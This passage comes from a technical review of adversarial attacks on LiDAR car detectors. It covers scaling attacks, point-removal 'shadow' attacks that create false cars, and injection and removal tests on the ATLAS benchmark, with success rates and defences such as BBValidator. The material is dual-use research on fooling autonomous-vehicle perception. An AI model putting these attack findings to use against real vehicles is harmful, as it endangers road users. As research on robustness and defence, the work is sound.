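| 0.8 | 17.45 | 60.35 | 64.95 |
| 1.2 | 48.64 | 70.29 | 74.08 |
| 1.4 | 7.37 | 21.81 | 66.16 |

All three columns use the same SECOND architecture. The detector trained on sizes within 20 per cent of the mean still finds almost nothing at a scale of 0.6, while the one trained on the wider range finds about half the cars. This is good evidence that the attack exploits a gap in the training data. However, the same scaling operation produced both the training cars and the attack, so the evidence would be stronger if Lu and Radha had also tested the retrained detectors on real cars of other sizes.

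Varying car sizes during training can also reduce accuracy. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) trained detectors on nuScenes, with and without random scaling of the cars, and tested them on a new driving dataset. The scaling cut the 3D AP of PV-RCNN from 30.20 to 12.02 and that of a version of SECOND from 28.21 to 10.40. The paper attributes the drop to unstable predicted boxes, which changed between consecutive scans even when nothing in the scene had moved. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the version of SECOND fell only from 37.25 to 31.94, so most of its loss again came from poorly fitting boxes.

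### Rare and damaged cars

Real cars differ in shape as well as size. *3D-VField* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2021) introduced CrashD, a simulated dataset for testing detectors on unusual cars. It contains 46,936 cars, half of them damaged in simulated collisions. Each damaged car also appears repaired in the same place, so any difference in the results comes from the damage. The "normal" cars resemble those on German and American roads today, and the "rare" ones are mostly old models. The simulated LiDAR imitates KITTI's.

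PointPillars, trained on KITTI, had these results without any attack:

| Cars | AP (IoU 0.7) | Missed at IoU 0.7 | Missed at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, undamaged | 65.20 | 26.5% | 1.0% |
| Normal, damaged | 43.67 | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| Rare, undamaged | 34.14 | 48.4% | 0.5% |
| Rare, damaged | 22.48 | 60.3% | 2.1% |

PointPillars misses nearly half of the undamaged rare cars at a threshold of 0.7, but only one in 200 at 0.5. These misses occur without any attack, so at 0.7 the raw success rate of any attack on the rare cars would start at about 48 per cent. The scenes contain only cars and an empty car park, which makes the cars easier to find than on a street, but this can't explain the gap between the two thresholds because both were applied to the same scenes.

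To make detectors better at handling unusual shapes, Lehner and colleagues deform one car in each training scene by sliding its points up to 30 cm along the sensor's line of sight, in patterns optimised to make a detector fail. Training on these scenes raised the AP on CrashD's rare damaged cars from 22.48 to 30.37. Wang and colleagues' mean-size correction raised it to 48.23, and the two methods together raised it to 76.42. Size accounted for more of the loss than shape did, even though CrashD was built to test shape. However, the size correction had the advantage of using the average dimensions of CrashD's cars.

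The same deformations also work as an attack. When optimised, they hid 63.4 per cent of KITTI cars from PointPillars, compared with 10.1 per cent for unoptimised deformations under the same limits. Training on unoptimised deformations lowered the attack's success rate only to 60.0 per cent, while training on optimised ones lowered it to 21.8 per cent. The blind scaling attack needs no optimisation, and an even spread of car sizes is enough to stop it. The deformation attack seems to depend much more on the specific detector, though it also transferred well to SECOND and Part-A².

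### Right place, wrong size

If success means making the car disappear from the detector's output, an attack that changes the car's reported size but not its location has failed. A planner that receives a box 80 cm too long will still avoid the car.

The size can still matter for safety because it affects where the near side of the box falls. If a 4 m car is enlarged to 4.8 m, a centred 4 m box stops 40 cm short of the real bumper, so the planner would overestimate the available room. If the car is shrunk to 3.2 m, the same box extends 40 cm past the bumper, and the planner would brake slightly early. Shrinking succeeds twice as often as enlarging but causes the safer error.

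Zhang, Guan and colleagues propose scoring the near sides directly. In the top-down view, they add the distance from the predicted nearest corner to the true one and the distance from each of the two adjacent predicted corners to the true edge of the car. If the total is G metres, the score is 1/(1 + G), so a threshold of 0.7 allows a total of 43 cm. A box of the wrong size can get a perfect score if it lines up with the sides of the car that face the sensor.

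In practice, the predicted boxes often don't line up with the car's near side. SECOND scored 53.3 near-side AP on KITTI when trained on KITTI, but 10.9 when trained on Waymo. Random scaling during training raised the Waymo-trained model's 3D AP on KITTI from 9.3 to 38.3, but raised its near-side AP only from 10.9 to 12.6. A defence that restores 3D AP by correcting box sizes may therefore do little to improve the estimated distance to the car's near side, which matters most for planning. Lu and Radha don't report near-side accuracy, so it is unclear whether this applies to their defence.

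It makes sense to count missed cars and badly sized boxes separately. Caesar and colleagues do this for nuScenes. They match boxes by their centres and compute a separate scale error, which is 1 minus the IoU after aligning position and heading. If a detector draws a box of the usual size around a car shrunk by 20 per cent, the scale error is 0.49, but the car still counts as found. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) defends this separation on the grounds that sparse LiDAR data often isn't enough to estimate an object's full extent. Lu and Radha, however, scored detections on nuScenes by 3D IoU with a threshold of 0.7, and SECOND's recall was 3.16 per cent when every car was shrunk by 20 per cent. It would probably have been much higher under the dataset's own matching rule.

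## Do labelled boxes without LiDAR points teach detectors to see cars that are not there?

They probably do, at least for PointPillars trained on KITTI. KITTI's annotators drew boxes around cars even where the LiDAR had recorded no points. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues argue that detectors trained on these boxes learn to infer a car from an empty region. They used this idea to build an attack that creates false cars by removing points instead of adding them. The attack was much less effective after they relabelled KITTI and retrained PointPillars, but they give too little detail to show how much of the effect came from the labels.

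### How many boxes are empty?

Kobayashi and colleagues counted 28,242 car boxes in KITTI, of which 332 contain no points and 2,820 contain ten or fewer. Their total is probably a misprint for 28,742, the figure Cheng and colleagues give. Cheng and colleagues' filter dropped a similar number of cars with ten points or fewer (2,898).

The number of completely empty boxes is less certain. In *Optimizing Learned Object Detection on Point Clouds from 3D Lidars*, Lambert, Takeuchi and Takeda report 326 empty boxes among the 14,357 cars in their training half of KITTI. If the total were 332, the other half would contain only six. Their table is also inconsistent, because removing the empty boxes lowers the combined count of cars, pedestrians and cyclists by 359 but the count of all objects by only 339. Whether the count is 326 in that half or 332 in total, roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the car labels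 are empty.

Lambert and colleagues found labels with few points at nearly every distance, so distance doesn't explain these boxes. Kobayashi and colleagues think the boxes exist because annotators were told to label every object, even a fully hidden one, using the camera images alongside the point clouds. In a test of a hiding attack, the detector would miss most of these cars even without the attack. This section considers their effect as training examples.

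### The attack and its success rates

The attack removes a patch of road from the point cloud. The gap resembles the "shadow" behind a real object, where no laser pulse arrives, and the attack succeeds if the detector detects an object there. Kobayashi and colleagues tuned the gap's shape on PointPillars and used the same shape on two other detectors, SECOND-IoU (a version of SECOND) and PointRCNN. All three were trained on KITTI.

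In a driving simulator, they recorded ten scans at each metre from 1 to 30 m and counted detections with a confidence above 0.1. In the physical test, they recorded 50 scans at each of five distances:

| Detector | Simulation: distances with about 100% success | Physical: 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 11–21 m | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 8–23 m | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
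| PointRCNN | None (0% throughout) | – | – | – | – | – |

The scans at each distance show the same scene and differ only by sensor noise, so ten successes in ten scans are closer to one independent result than to ten. When the simulated vehicle drove towards the gap from 30 m away, PointPillars detected the false car in 33 of 80 scans. A camera-based detector running alongside it detected nothing, but a system that accepts a detection from either sensor would still have registered the false car.

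Success rates against PointPillars were similar in four other simulated streets, at about 90 per cent or more between 12 and 19 m. In an earlier version of the work, *WIP*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2024) tuned the gap's position for each of ten city scenes, but success rates still varied much more, from 4 to 100 per cent, with an average of 58 per cent. PointRCNN again detected no false cars.

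The 2025 paper assumes that the detectors would report nothing on the same stretch of road without the attack, but it gives no results for that condition. However, the false car disappears at shorter and longer distances, so something else in the scene is unlikely to have caused it.

Kobayashi and colleagues also propose a defence, BBValidator, which counts the points inside each reported box and discards the box if there are too few. Raising the bottom of the box by a few centimetres before counting excludes most points on the road. With suitable settings, BBValidator removed every false car from 111 scans in which the attack had succeeded. PointPillars' AP on clean KITTI data was 77.29 without the defence and changed by at most 0.013 with it.

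This suggests that PointPillars finds few real cars from empty regions alone, since discarding those boxes would otherwise have lowered its AP. The result may also reflect KITTI's scoring, which leaves out the most heavily hidden cars. The defence works whatever the cause of the false detections, so we can't tell from its success whether the labels caused them.

### Empty labels or ordinary shadows?

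PointPillars checks for cars at every position in its top-down grid, including positions without points. During training, a template that overlaps a labelled box enough counts as correct even if the box contains no points. The detector can learn to predict an empty box only from its surroundings, such as the outline of the gap in the points.

Lambert and colleagues describe PointRCNN as first picking out the points that belong to objects and then proposing a box from each. An empty region has no such points, so it produces no proposals. This would explain why the attack failed on PointRCNN even though the detector was trained on the same labels. The labels can't be the whole explanation, because the detector's design determines whether it can learn from an empty box.

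The rival explanation is that detectors learn from ordinary cars to use gaps in the LiDAR points as clues. Nearly every car in every dataset has an empty region, or shadow, behind it. Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) describe shadows as important clues for detection. They also cite a defence called Shadow-Catcher, which detects faked objects by their lack of a shadow.

But a region may have no points either because the laser passed through it, which makes it free space, or because the laser never reached it (Hu, Ziglar and colleagues, 2019, *What You See is What You Get*). Many detectors process only the points, so the two cases are hard for them to tell apart. Tracing each beam from the sensor to the point it hit shows which regions the laser never reached, and only those can hide a car.

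A shadow is good evidence of a car if there are also points on the car that casts it, and it can be weak evidence of a second car if it lies behind something large enough to hide one. A gap in an open lane meets neither condition. The back of a car 15 m away would return about 500 points to KITTI's sensor, by the estimate in the first section, so a car in plain view there would not leave an empty patch. PointPillars is therefore wrong to report a car in such a gap, even if it learned to use shadows from ordinary cars. In that case, the weakness would lie in how the detector uses shadows, and relabelling the dataset might not remove it.

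Training PointPillars without the empty labels can test the two explanations. If the detector learned to report cars in gaps from those labels, it should mostly stop doing so. If it learned this from ordinary cars, removing the empty 1 or 2 per cent of labels should change little.

### Retraining on other labels

Kobayashi and colleagues ran a version of this test, comparing PointPillars models trained on KITTI, nuScenes, Lyft, and a copy of KITTI relabelled under a rule similar to that of nuScenes, which requires each box to contain at least one LiDAR point. The attack failed on the nuScenes and Lyft models and was much less effective on the relabelled KITTI model. They plot the success rates by distance but don't state them in the text.

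The results for nuScenes and Lyft are weak evidence about the labels, because the datasets differ from KITTI in other ways. Their cars are larger, and the gap's shape was tuned on a KITTI-trained detector. nuScenes also used a sensor with half as many beams as KITTI's, and Caesar and colleagues combined up to ten consecutive scans to give their PointPillars baseline a denser point cloud. MMDetection3D, a software toolbox for training detectors, also loads ten scans and leaves out reflection strength by default, according to its guide *NuScenes Dataset for 3D Object Detection*.

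A detector trained this way may do badly on scans from a simulated 64-beam sensor. Kobayashi and colleagues don't report whether the nuScenes and Lyft models could detect cars that were actually in the simulated scenes, and the attack would also have failed against a model that detected no cars at all.

The relabelled version of KITTI is a much better comparison, since the sensor, streets and cars stay the same. Ordinary cars and their shadows were still in the training data, yet the attack lost much of its effect. This is the best evidence that the labels matter. However, the paper doesn't report how many boxes the new rule removed, how accurate the retrained detector was on clean data, or whether the result held across several training runs.

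Other researchers would have to redo the relabelling to check the result. The public files, *Artifacts from "Invisible but Detected"* (2025), include scans from the main experiments but list neither the new labels nor the retrained detectors. In the appendix on reproducing the work, Kobayashi and colleagues list only two major claims, one about tuning the gap's shape and one about the defence.

They conclude that the attack works only against detectors trained on datasets that label objects without points. This conclusion is broader than their experiment, which covered one such dataset and one detector. They didn't retrain SECOND-IoU, and they leave other datasets with similar rules to future work.

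### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would train the same detector with and without the near-empty boxes, several times each, and measure both the attack's success rate and the clean AP. It would also have to distinguish between two ways of removing a label:

- Deleting the label turns the region into background, so the detector learns that a gap like this contains no car.
- Excluding the region from the training error teaches the detector nothing about it either way.

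If the attack fails after both methods, the empty labels were the cause. If it fails only after deletion, the detector had probably learned from ordinary cars to use gaps as a cue, and the new background examples suppressed this. Kobayashi and colleagues don't say which method they used.

A control version should delete the same number of labels from clearly visible cars. Missing labels can lower a detector's confidence in general, and this alone might push its confidence in a false car below 0.1.

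Varying the minimum number of points would also help. BBValidator needed a threshold of 19 points to remove all the false cars when the bottom of the box wasn't raised, so at least one false car's box contained 18 points, probably from the road around the gap. Labels with a handful of points may therefore resemble the false cars more closely than empty labels do. If so, the success rate should keep falling as the minimum rises from 1 to 5, 10 and 20.

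Lambert and colleagues have already done half of this experiment, without an attack. They trained SECOND on KITTI's cars with different minimum numbers of points, excluded the other boxes from the training error, and tested every version on the same unfiltered validation data:

| Minimum points per box | Cars left for training | AP, moderate difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,357 | 77.98 |
| 1 | 14,031 | 78.36 |
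| 4 | 13,536 | 78.86 |
| 10 | 12,470 | 78.31 |
| 30 | 9,613 | 77.97 |
| 50 | 8,095 | 70.33 |
| 100 | 5,723 | 61.63 |

Removing the third of the cars with the fewest LiDAR points did not lower SECOND's AP. Setting a minimum point count that decreased with distance, in line with the number of points a car should return, raised the AP to 85.80. Some of that increase may come from the scoring. If the AP calculation used KITTI's 11 recall positions, which were standard at the time, reaching one more position could raise AP by as much as 9 points. On KITTI's separate test set, a version with this filter and an extra distance input scored 74.94, compared with 73.66 for the original SECOND.

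Lambert and colleagues didn't test the attack when they measured clean accuracy. Kobayashi and colleagues did test it, but they didn't report clean accuracy for the detector they retrained on relabelled KITTI. The two groups also used different detectors. Measuring both clean accuracy and the attack on PointPillars and SECOND would take only a few training runs on a small dataset.

### What nuScenes and Waymo do with such boxes

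The nuScenes annotators used interpolation to save time, which can place boxes where no sensor recorded anything. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) explain in *nuScenes Revisited* that the team discarded boxes with no LiDAR or radar points because these boxes probably marked hidden or distant objects.

Boxes with only radar points remain, and whether a LiDAR detector trains on them depends on the software. A setting in MMDetection3D's loading code determines whether it accepts any box marked as valid, which generally means at least one LiDAR or radar point, or only boxes with at least one LiDAR point. Two detectors "trained on nuScenes" may therefore have learned from different sets of boxes.

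Under the nuScenes rule, a real car that returns no points has no label, so a detector's correct guess at its position counts as a false positive. In KITTI, the same car may have a label, in which case training rewards the guess.

Waymo Open excludes empty boxes from scoring, but teams can choose whether to train on them, so it would be a good dataset for repeating the experiment with a different sensor. Kobayashi and colleagues didn't test a detector trained on Waymo.

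Some training software already sets a minimum number of points per box, but this doesn't necessarily remove near-empty labels. The KITTI example in MMDetection3D's *Learn about Configs* requires at least five points for a car, but only for cars that it copies into other scenes, so the near-empty boxes in the original scenes stay in the training data.

Detector training can ignore labels for cars that briefly disappear from view, even if the dataset keeps them for tracking. Lambert and colleagues trained SECOND this way without reducing its accuracy. This weakens the argument by Kobayashi and colleagues that the attack will remain a concern because tracking software needs those labels.

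## Does pasting objects into training scenes make false cars more convincing?

Pasting objects into training scenes may make false cars more convincing, but the evidence is indirect. Many LiDAR detectors are trained with ground-truth sampling, in which software cuts cars from some scenes and pastes them into others. Zhang and colleagues, who built the ATLAS benchmark of simulated laser attacks, found that the detectors that best withstand the removal of a real car's points tend to be the ones most easily fooled by an injected car. They attribute this to ground-truth sampling, but they never compare a detector trained with pasting to the same detector trained without it. Their results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, that a detector good at finding real cars also finds good copies of them.

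### How ground-truth sampling works

Yan, Mao and Li (2018) introduced object pasting in *SECOND*, along with the detector of that name, because they had too few labelled objects. The detector checks about 70,000 template boxes in each KITTI scan. A scan usually contains only a few labelled objects, each matching four to six templates, so nearly all the training examples are background. Most of the points also fall outside labelled objects. In *Quantifying Data Augmentation for LiDAR based 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2020) counted an average of 19,047 points per KITTI training scene within the camera's view, with only 1,382 inside labelled boxes.

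Ground-truth sampling adds objects in four steps:

1. Before training, cut out the points of every labelled object in the training set and store them with their box and class.
2. Each time a scene comes up in training, draw several objects from this store at random.
3. Discard any whose box would collide with another object.
4. Add the points and labels of the rest to the scene.

Pasting cars into training scenes substantially improves detection on KITTI. Hahner and colleagues trained PointPillars with the usual random rotations, flips and shifts, and its AP on moderately difficult cars rose from 70.35 without pasting to 77.01 with up to 15 pasted cars per scene.

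Pasting helps less on larger datasets. *Real-Aug* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that on nuScenes, CenterPoint, a detector that looks for the centres of objects instead of correcting template boxes, had an mAP of 59.4 without pasting and 59.5 with it. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that on Waymo Open, pasting lowered the vehicle AP of PV-RCNN from 71.22 to 71.01. ATLAS also uses Waymo, so pasting may contribute little to the high accuracy of its best detectors.

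### What pasted objects get wrong

A pasted object can have points where the sensor could not have recorded any. Hu and colleagues, who studied free space and hidden space in LiDAR scans, show a trailer pasted behind a wall that should block it from view. Plain pasting also keeps the original points behind the new object, so a pasted car may cast no shadow in the scan.

Two ways of correcting badly placed objects have been tested on nuScenes. The first removes whatever the sensor couldn't have seen, which deletes many pasted objects entirely. The second keeps the pasted object and removes the part of the scene that would hide it, such as a section of wall. Plain pasting raised the average precision (AP) for buses from 39.3 to 51.1, even with badly placed objects. The AP was 41.6 with the first correction and 53.0 with the second.

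Pasting mostly preserves the link between distance and point density. Plain pasting puts each object at about the same position relative to the sensor as in its original scene, so nearby cars still have many points and distant cars few. Variants that move objects to random distances without adjusting their points break this link. *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for Lidar 3D Object Detection* (Hu, Duan and Ma, 2022) avoids this by keeping the distance fixed and rotating the object around the sensor until it lands in free space.

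Most cars in KITTI are within 25 m of the sensor, and so are most pasted cars, because they keep their original distances. *Pattern-Aware Data Augmentation for LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (Hu and Waslander, 2021) moves some objects to twice their distance and keeps only every second row and column of their points. This leaves a quarter of the points, as many as a real object would have at that distance. The method improved PV-RCNN's AP by more than 0.7 percentage points for cars beyond 25 m.

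Pasting can also put objects out of context, and Zhan and colleagues warn of cyclists appearing on motorways. In nuScenes, pasting raised the ratio of bicycle cells to background cells in the detector's grid 19-fold. CenterPoint then detected more of the real bicycles but also produced more false bicycle detections. For cars, which are already common, the ratio rose by only 1 per cent.

Šebek, Pokorný and colleagues (2022), in *Real3D-Aug*, combine several repairs. They put cyclists on the road and pedestrians beside it, keep the distance and viewing angle, and delete every point that the new arrangement would hide. The table compares plain pasting with four more realistic variants on KITTI, by AP at moderate difficulty:

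| Variant | Detector | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate into free space | SECOND | 81.95 → 81.47 | 52.96 → 53.93 | 64.09 → 69.75 |
| Thin out and move farther away | PV-RCNN | 84.50 → 84.79 | 58.05 → 58.57 | 71.74 → 72.03 |
| Match position, heading, height and context | SECOND | 81.4 → 81.7 | 52.4 → 54.0 | 65.3 → 68.2 |
| Place on road or pavement, delete hidden points | PV-RCNN | – | 59.33 → 66.55 | 72.55 → 65.06 |

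Placing pasted objects realistically hardly changes the results for cars, the class most relevant to ATLAS. It usually improves the results for pedestrians and cyclists, perhaps because they have few points and irregular shapes and are easy to confuse with clutter when pasted inside a wall.

The gains on nuScenes are larger. Real-Aug raised CenterPoint's mAP from 59.5 to 64.1 and its AP for bicycles by 17 points, which suggests that it removed many false bicycle detections. About two thirds of the mAP gain came from scaling back the pasting in the last quarter of training, so that the detector finished on more realistic scenes.

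### Does pasting make detectors overfit?

If a detector sees the same cars again and again in different scenes, it may learn those particular cars too well. Eskandar and colleagues looked for this by training three detectors with and without pasting and testing them on unfamiliar data. They trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, and trained on KITTI and tested on KITTI scans reduced from 64 beams to 32 or 16. The AP without and with pasting was:

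| Test | PV-RCNN | SECOND | VOTR-TSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Waymo to nuScenes | 20.36 → 15.86 | 17.84 → 17.86 | 21.32 → 20.15 |
| Cars, KITTI to 16 beams | 54.07 → 57.61 | 50.71 → 55.01 | 55.61 → 59.37 |
| Pedestrians, KITTI to 16 beams | 27.13 → 14.45 | 16.63 → 9.69 | 21.71 → 19.04 |
| Cyclists, KITTI to 32 beams | 50.30 → 60.54 | 39.10 → 51.04 | 49.76 → 62.13 |

They suggest that the losses come from overfitting to the shapes in the training data. In support of this, pasting in KITTI cars as well as Waymo cars brought PV-RCNN back to 20.57 on nuScenes. But pasting helped with cars on 16 beams, and it made no difference to SECOND on nuScenes. Mixing datasets can also lower scores, as when VOTR-TSD, a transformer-based detector, fell to 35.86 on cars with 16 beams. Pasting affects how well a detector performs on new data, but whether it helps or hurts depends on the class and the detector.

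None of this measures attacks, and the closest to a direct test is an experiment by Zhan and colleagues, who trained CenterPoint on nuScenes without pasting and then tested it on validation scenes with pasted objects. It kept only 74.4 per cent of its mAP under plain pasting, but 93.3 per cent when the objects had realistic positions, headings, heights and classes. Allowing classes that didn't belong in the scene was the most damaging single change, lowering the figure to 79.5 per cent.

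A detector that has never trained on pasted objects therefore seems worse at finding them when they are out of place. If training with pasting removes this difference, it could also make injected cars more convincing. Zhan and colleagues didn't run the same test on a detector trained with pasting. Their score also averages ten classes, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for cars.

### What ATLAS measured

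ATLAS consists of altered copies of Waymo's validation scenes, which are 195 drives of about 20 seconds each. Each drive alternates between 32 clean scans and 32 attacked ones. Six versions of the data contain injected cars and six have points removed, totaling more than 460,000 point clouds.

The injected cars are copies of labelled Waymo vehicles with 100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 LiDAR points. In three versions of the attack, the copy keeps 15 to 20 m ahead of the test vehicle as it drives. In the other three, the copy stands still on the road, and the test vehicle approaches until the copy is 15 to 20 m ahead in the last attacked scan.

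The removal attack deletes most or all of the points in a 10- to 60-degree sector centred on a real vehicle, at rates taken from published hardware tests.

ATLAS reports the raw success rate for both kinds of attack as a share of all attacked targets. A predicted box counts as detecting the injected or real car if the IoU is at least 0.7. Zhang and colleagues don't state a confidence threshold.

The table lists the nine detectors by their clean mAP at Waymo's harder difficulty level. The injection column is for stationary cars with 500–1,000 points:

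| Detector | Scans used | Clean mAP | Injection ASR | Removal ASR, 20° | Removal ASR, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
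| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Zhang and colleagues ranked the detectors by their average resistance to each of the two kinds of attack and found that detectors more resistant to one kind tended to be less resistant to the other (R² = 0.87). Most detectors assigned a confidence above 0.7 to at least a fifth of the false cars, so not all of these were borderline cases. LoGoNet also uses camera images, in which no injected car appears, but they didn't protect it.

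The R² of 0.87 is between the two rankings and does not involve accuracy. Accuracy is a weaker predictor of injection success, with an R² of about 0.54 between clean mAP and injection success across the nine rows above. The number of scans seems to matter more. Injection success is 32 to 37 per cent for the single-scan detectors and 45 to 54 per cent for the multi-scan ones. DSVT, a single-scan detector, is almost as accurate as the top three but detects 37 per cent of the injected cars, while the much less accurate multi-scan CenterPoint-4f detects 45 per cent.

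The four multi-scan results aren't independent, because MSF and PTT take their initial boxes from CenterPoint-4f. If CenterPoint-4f proposes a box for an injected car, the other three detectors start from that box.

### Why Zhang and colleagues blame pasting

There are two possible explanations for the injection results. Detectors with a memory might carry a false car over from one scan to the next, or training on pasted cars might have taught them that inserted cars are normal. A module called Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT) was built and added to PHiM to distinguish between these explanations. LOT predicts which parts of the scene should be occupied, compares this with the current scan, and filters out doubtful points before the detector looks for objects.

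With LOT, removal succeeded less often in all six settings, by up to 4.6 percentage points. Injection succeeded more often in five settings and slightly less often in the hardest moving-car setting, where its success rate fell from 0.282 to 0.275. The average increase across all six was about 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues reason that errors building up over time can't explain the increase in injection success, because LOT works within a single scan. They conclude that the result supports the pasting explanation.

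This argument by elimination works only if there are no other explanations. LOT also raised PHiM's clean mAP from 48.97 to 54.28, so the version with LOT might find more cars of every kind, including injected ones. It also learned from maps of where the labelled boxes are, which could make it favour anything shaped like a car. Neither the experiment nor anything in the appendix varies pasting. Zhang and colleagues write that "many" detectors train with ground-truth sampling, but don't list which of the nine did. In the abstract they say they "trace" the weakness to pasting, but in the discussion they say only that pasting "may" be the cause.

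They also argue that pasting resembles injection because pasted objects ignore occlusion. But ATLAS takes care to get occlusion right:

| | Plain pasting in training | Injection in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the objects | Training scenes | Waymo vehicles, split not stated |
| Distance | As in the original scene | New |
| Object's points behind a closer surface | Kept | Removed |
| Scene points behind the object | Kept | Almost all removed |

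The injected car has a shadow and the pasted one may not, so they can't have occlusion errors in common. Pasting could still teach a detector to accept a car that doesn't fit its surroundings.

### A better detector finds more copies

An injected car in ATLAS is a copy of a real one, with realistic reflection strengths and its wheels on the ground, so a single scan may contain no sign that it is false. A detector that reports the copy is behaving as trained, and one that finds more real cars should also find more copies.

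Extra scans can help a detector find both injected cars and cars that an attacker is trying to remove. CenterPoint-4f merges four scans into one point cloud, so a stationary car, real or injected, has about four times as many points on it. During a removal attack, the older scans may still contain the missing car. With a removal sector 40 degrees wide, the attack succeeded against CenterPoint-4f about 47 per cent of the time when only the newest scan was attacked, and about 90 per cent when all four were. A detector that can use more evidence would therefore look weak in injection tests and strong in removal tests.

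The IoU threshold could have the same effect. If two detectors report an injected car with IoUs of 0.65 and 0.75, and only the second meets the threshold, the first counts as having resisted the attack, even though a planner would brake for either box. In a removal test that leaves a few points on a real car, the same boxes would mean that the first detector had missed the car and the second had found it. More accurate boxes therefore raise the injection rate and lower the removal rate. Reporting more low-confidence boxes does the same if no confidence threshold excludes them.

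The injection rates are surprisingly low for copies of real cars. Based on the sensor's resolution, the back of an average Waymo vehicle 15 to 20 m away should return very roughly 700 to 1,300 points. The densest copies come close to this, yet CenterPoint detected only 10 per cent of them when they moved with the test vehicle. Neither explanation fits this well, because a detector that readily detects pasted cars, or one that detects good copies, should have reported most of them.

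Distance may be part of the answer. CenterPoint detected 32 per cent of the stationary copies as cars, but it processes one scan at a time and can't distinguish a stationary car from a moving one. The main difference is that the stationary copies spend most of the attack farther away, at distances where a few hundred points are normal or even plentiful for a car.

The copies may also be less faithful than they seem. The published procedure turns each one to face roughly the same way as the test vehicle, without matching the side that the sensor recorded. A car recorded from the front would then have its points on the side facing away from the sensor. ATLAS also describes the copies' position inconsistently, centring them on their labelled box in the text but on the average of their points in the pseudocode. If the code follows the pseudocode and doesn't shift the box to match, some correct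 detections would fall below the IoU threshold and count as failed attacks.

### When no points are left

Removal success follows the share of points deleted more closely than the width of the sector:

| Sector width | Points deleted | CenterPoint ASR | PTT ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 97% | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 20° | 100% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 30° | 99% | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 40° | 98% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 50° | 90% | 0.77 | 0.51 |
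| 60° | 90% | 0.77 | 0.50 |

At 20 degrees, the attack deletes every point in the sector and succeeds almost every time against eight of the nine detectors. A single-scan LiDAR detector has nothing left to detect there, so a success rate near 1.00 is almost no evidence about its design. It could resist the attack only by guessing that the gap contains a car, which is the mistake that the shadow attack on PointPillars exploits. CenterPoint-4f has the lowest rate at this width, 0.94, perhaps because earlier scans still contained the car.

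The 50 and 60 degree settings are more informative because a car that returned 1,000 points keeps about 100, enough for a good detector to find it. These settings mostly measure how well a detector finds sparse cars, an ability that also helps it detect an injected car with 100 to 200 points.

### Which cars did ATLAS copy?

Zhang and colleagues say that the injected cars come from Waymo Open, but not whether they come from its training scenes or from its validation scenes, which the detectors had never seen. If they come from the training scenes, the detectors may have trained on the same cars, and those trained with pasting may have seen them many times in different surroundings. The injection rate could then be high partly because the detectors memorised those cars.

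Injecting cars from each split separately would show how much this matters. Testing pasting itself would require training the same detector without pasting, with plain pasting, and with pasting that handles occlusion, then attacking each version with the same injected cars. How often each version detects the injected cars should be compared with how often it detects real cars at the same distance and with the same number of points. If plain pasting raises only the detection rate for injected cars, Zhang and colleagues are right about the cause, but if both rates rise together, the detector has just become better at finding cars.

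## How do class, distance and point density change the measured success rate?

An attack's success rate is an average over its targets, so it depends on how many of them are far away, small or thinly covered with points. Take an attack that hides 10 per cent of near cars and 60 per cent of far cars, in two datasets with different shares of each:

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Near cars (10% hidden) | 80% of targets | 40% of targets |
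| Far cars (60% hidden) | 20% of targets | 60% of targets |
| Overall success rate | 20% | 40% |
| Rate if half the targets were near | 35% | 35% |

The attack has twice the measured success rate on dataset B, although it hides the same share of near cars in both datasets and the same share of far cars. The difference comes from the mix of near and far cars, and it disappears in the last row, where both datasets have the same mix.

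### Reweighting to a common mix

To reweight a success rate, divide the targets into groups, such as distance ranges. If w is a group's share of the targets and q is the success rate within it, then

overall rate = Σ (w × q), summed over the groups

Each dataset keeps its own values of q, but both use the same values of w. Any reasonable mix works if the study states it and also reports the rate for each group.

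Without reweighting, an attack can even have a higher overall success rate on the dataset where it is weaker at every distance. Suppose the attack hides only 8 per cent of near cars and 55 per cent of far cars in dataset B. Both rates are now lower than in dataset A, yet the overall rate is 36 per cent on B and 20 per cent on A.

Reweighting doesn't help much if a group contains few objects. If dataset A had only 20 far cars, the 60 per cent measured on them would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Giving those cars half the total weight would carry half of that error into the overall rate.

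The groups also need to be comparable across the two datasets. Matching by distance alone leaves a difference in point density, because a car 30 m away returns far fewer points to the nuScenes sensor than to KITTI's.

### Cars, pedestrians and cyclists

Chandorkar and colleagues compared losses by class, distance and point density for four detectors on nuScenes and Waymo Open. PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt divide the scene into pillars, while CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D use voxels. Three of the five attacks add, move or remove points, and a fourth disrupts the detector's internal features. The fifth, LiDAttack, had little effect.

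They group pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as "safety critical" classes. Each cell below gives the percentage of AP lost on nuScenes, for cars and then for these classes:

| Detector | Adding points | Moving points | Removing points | Feature-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
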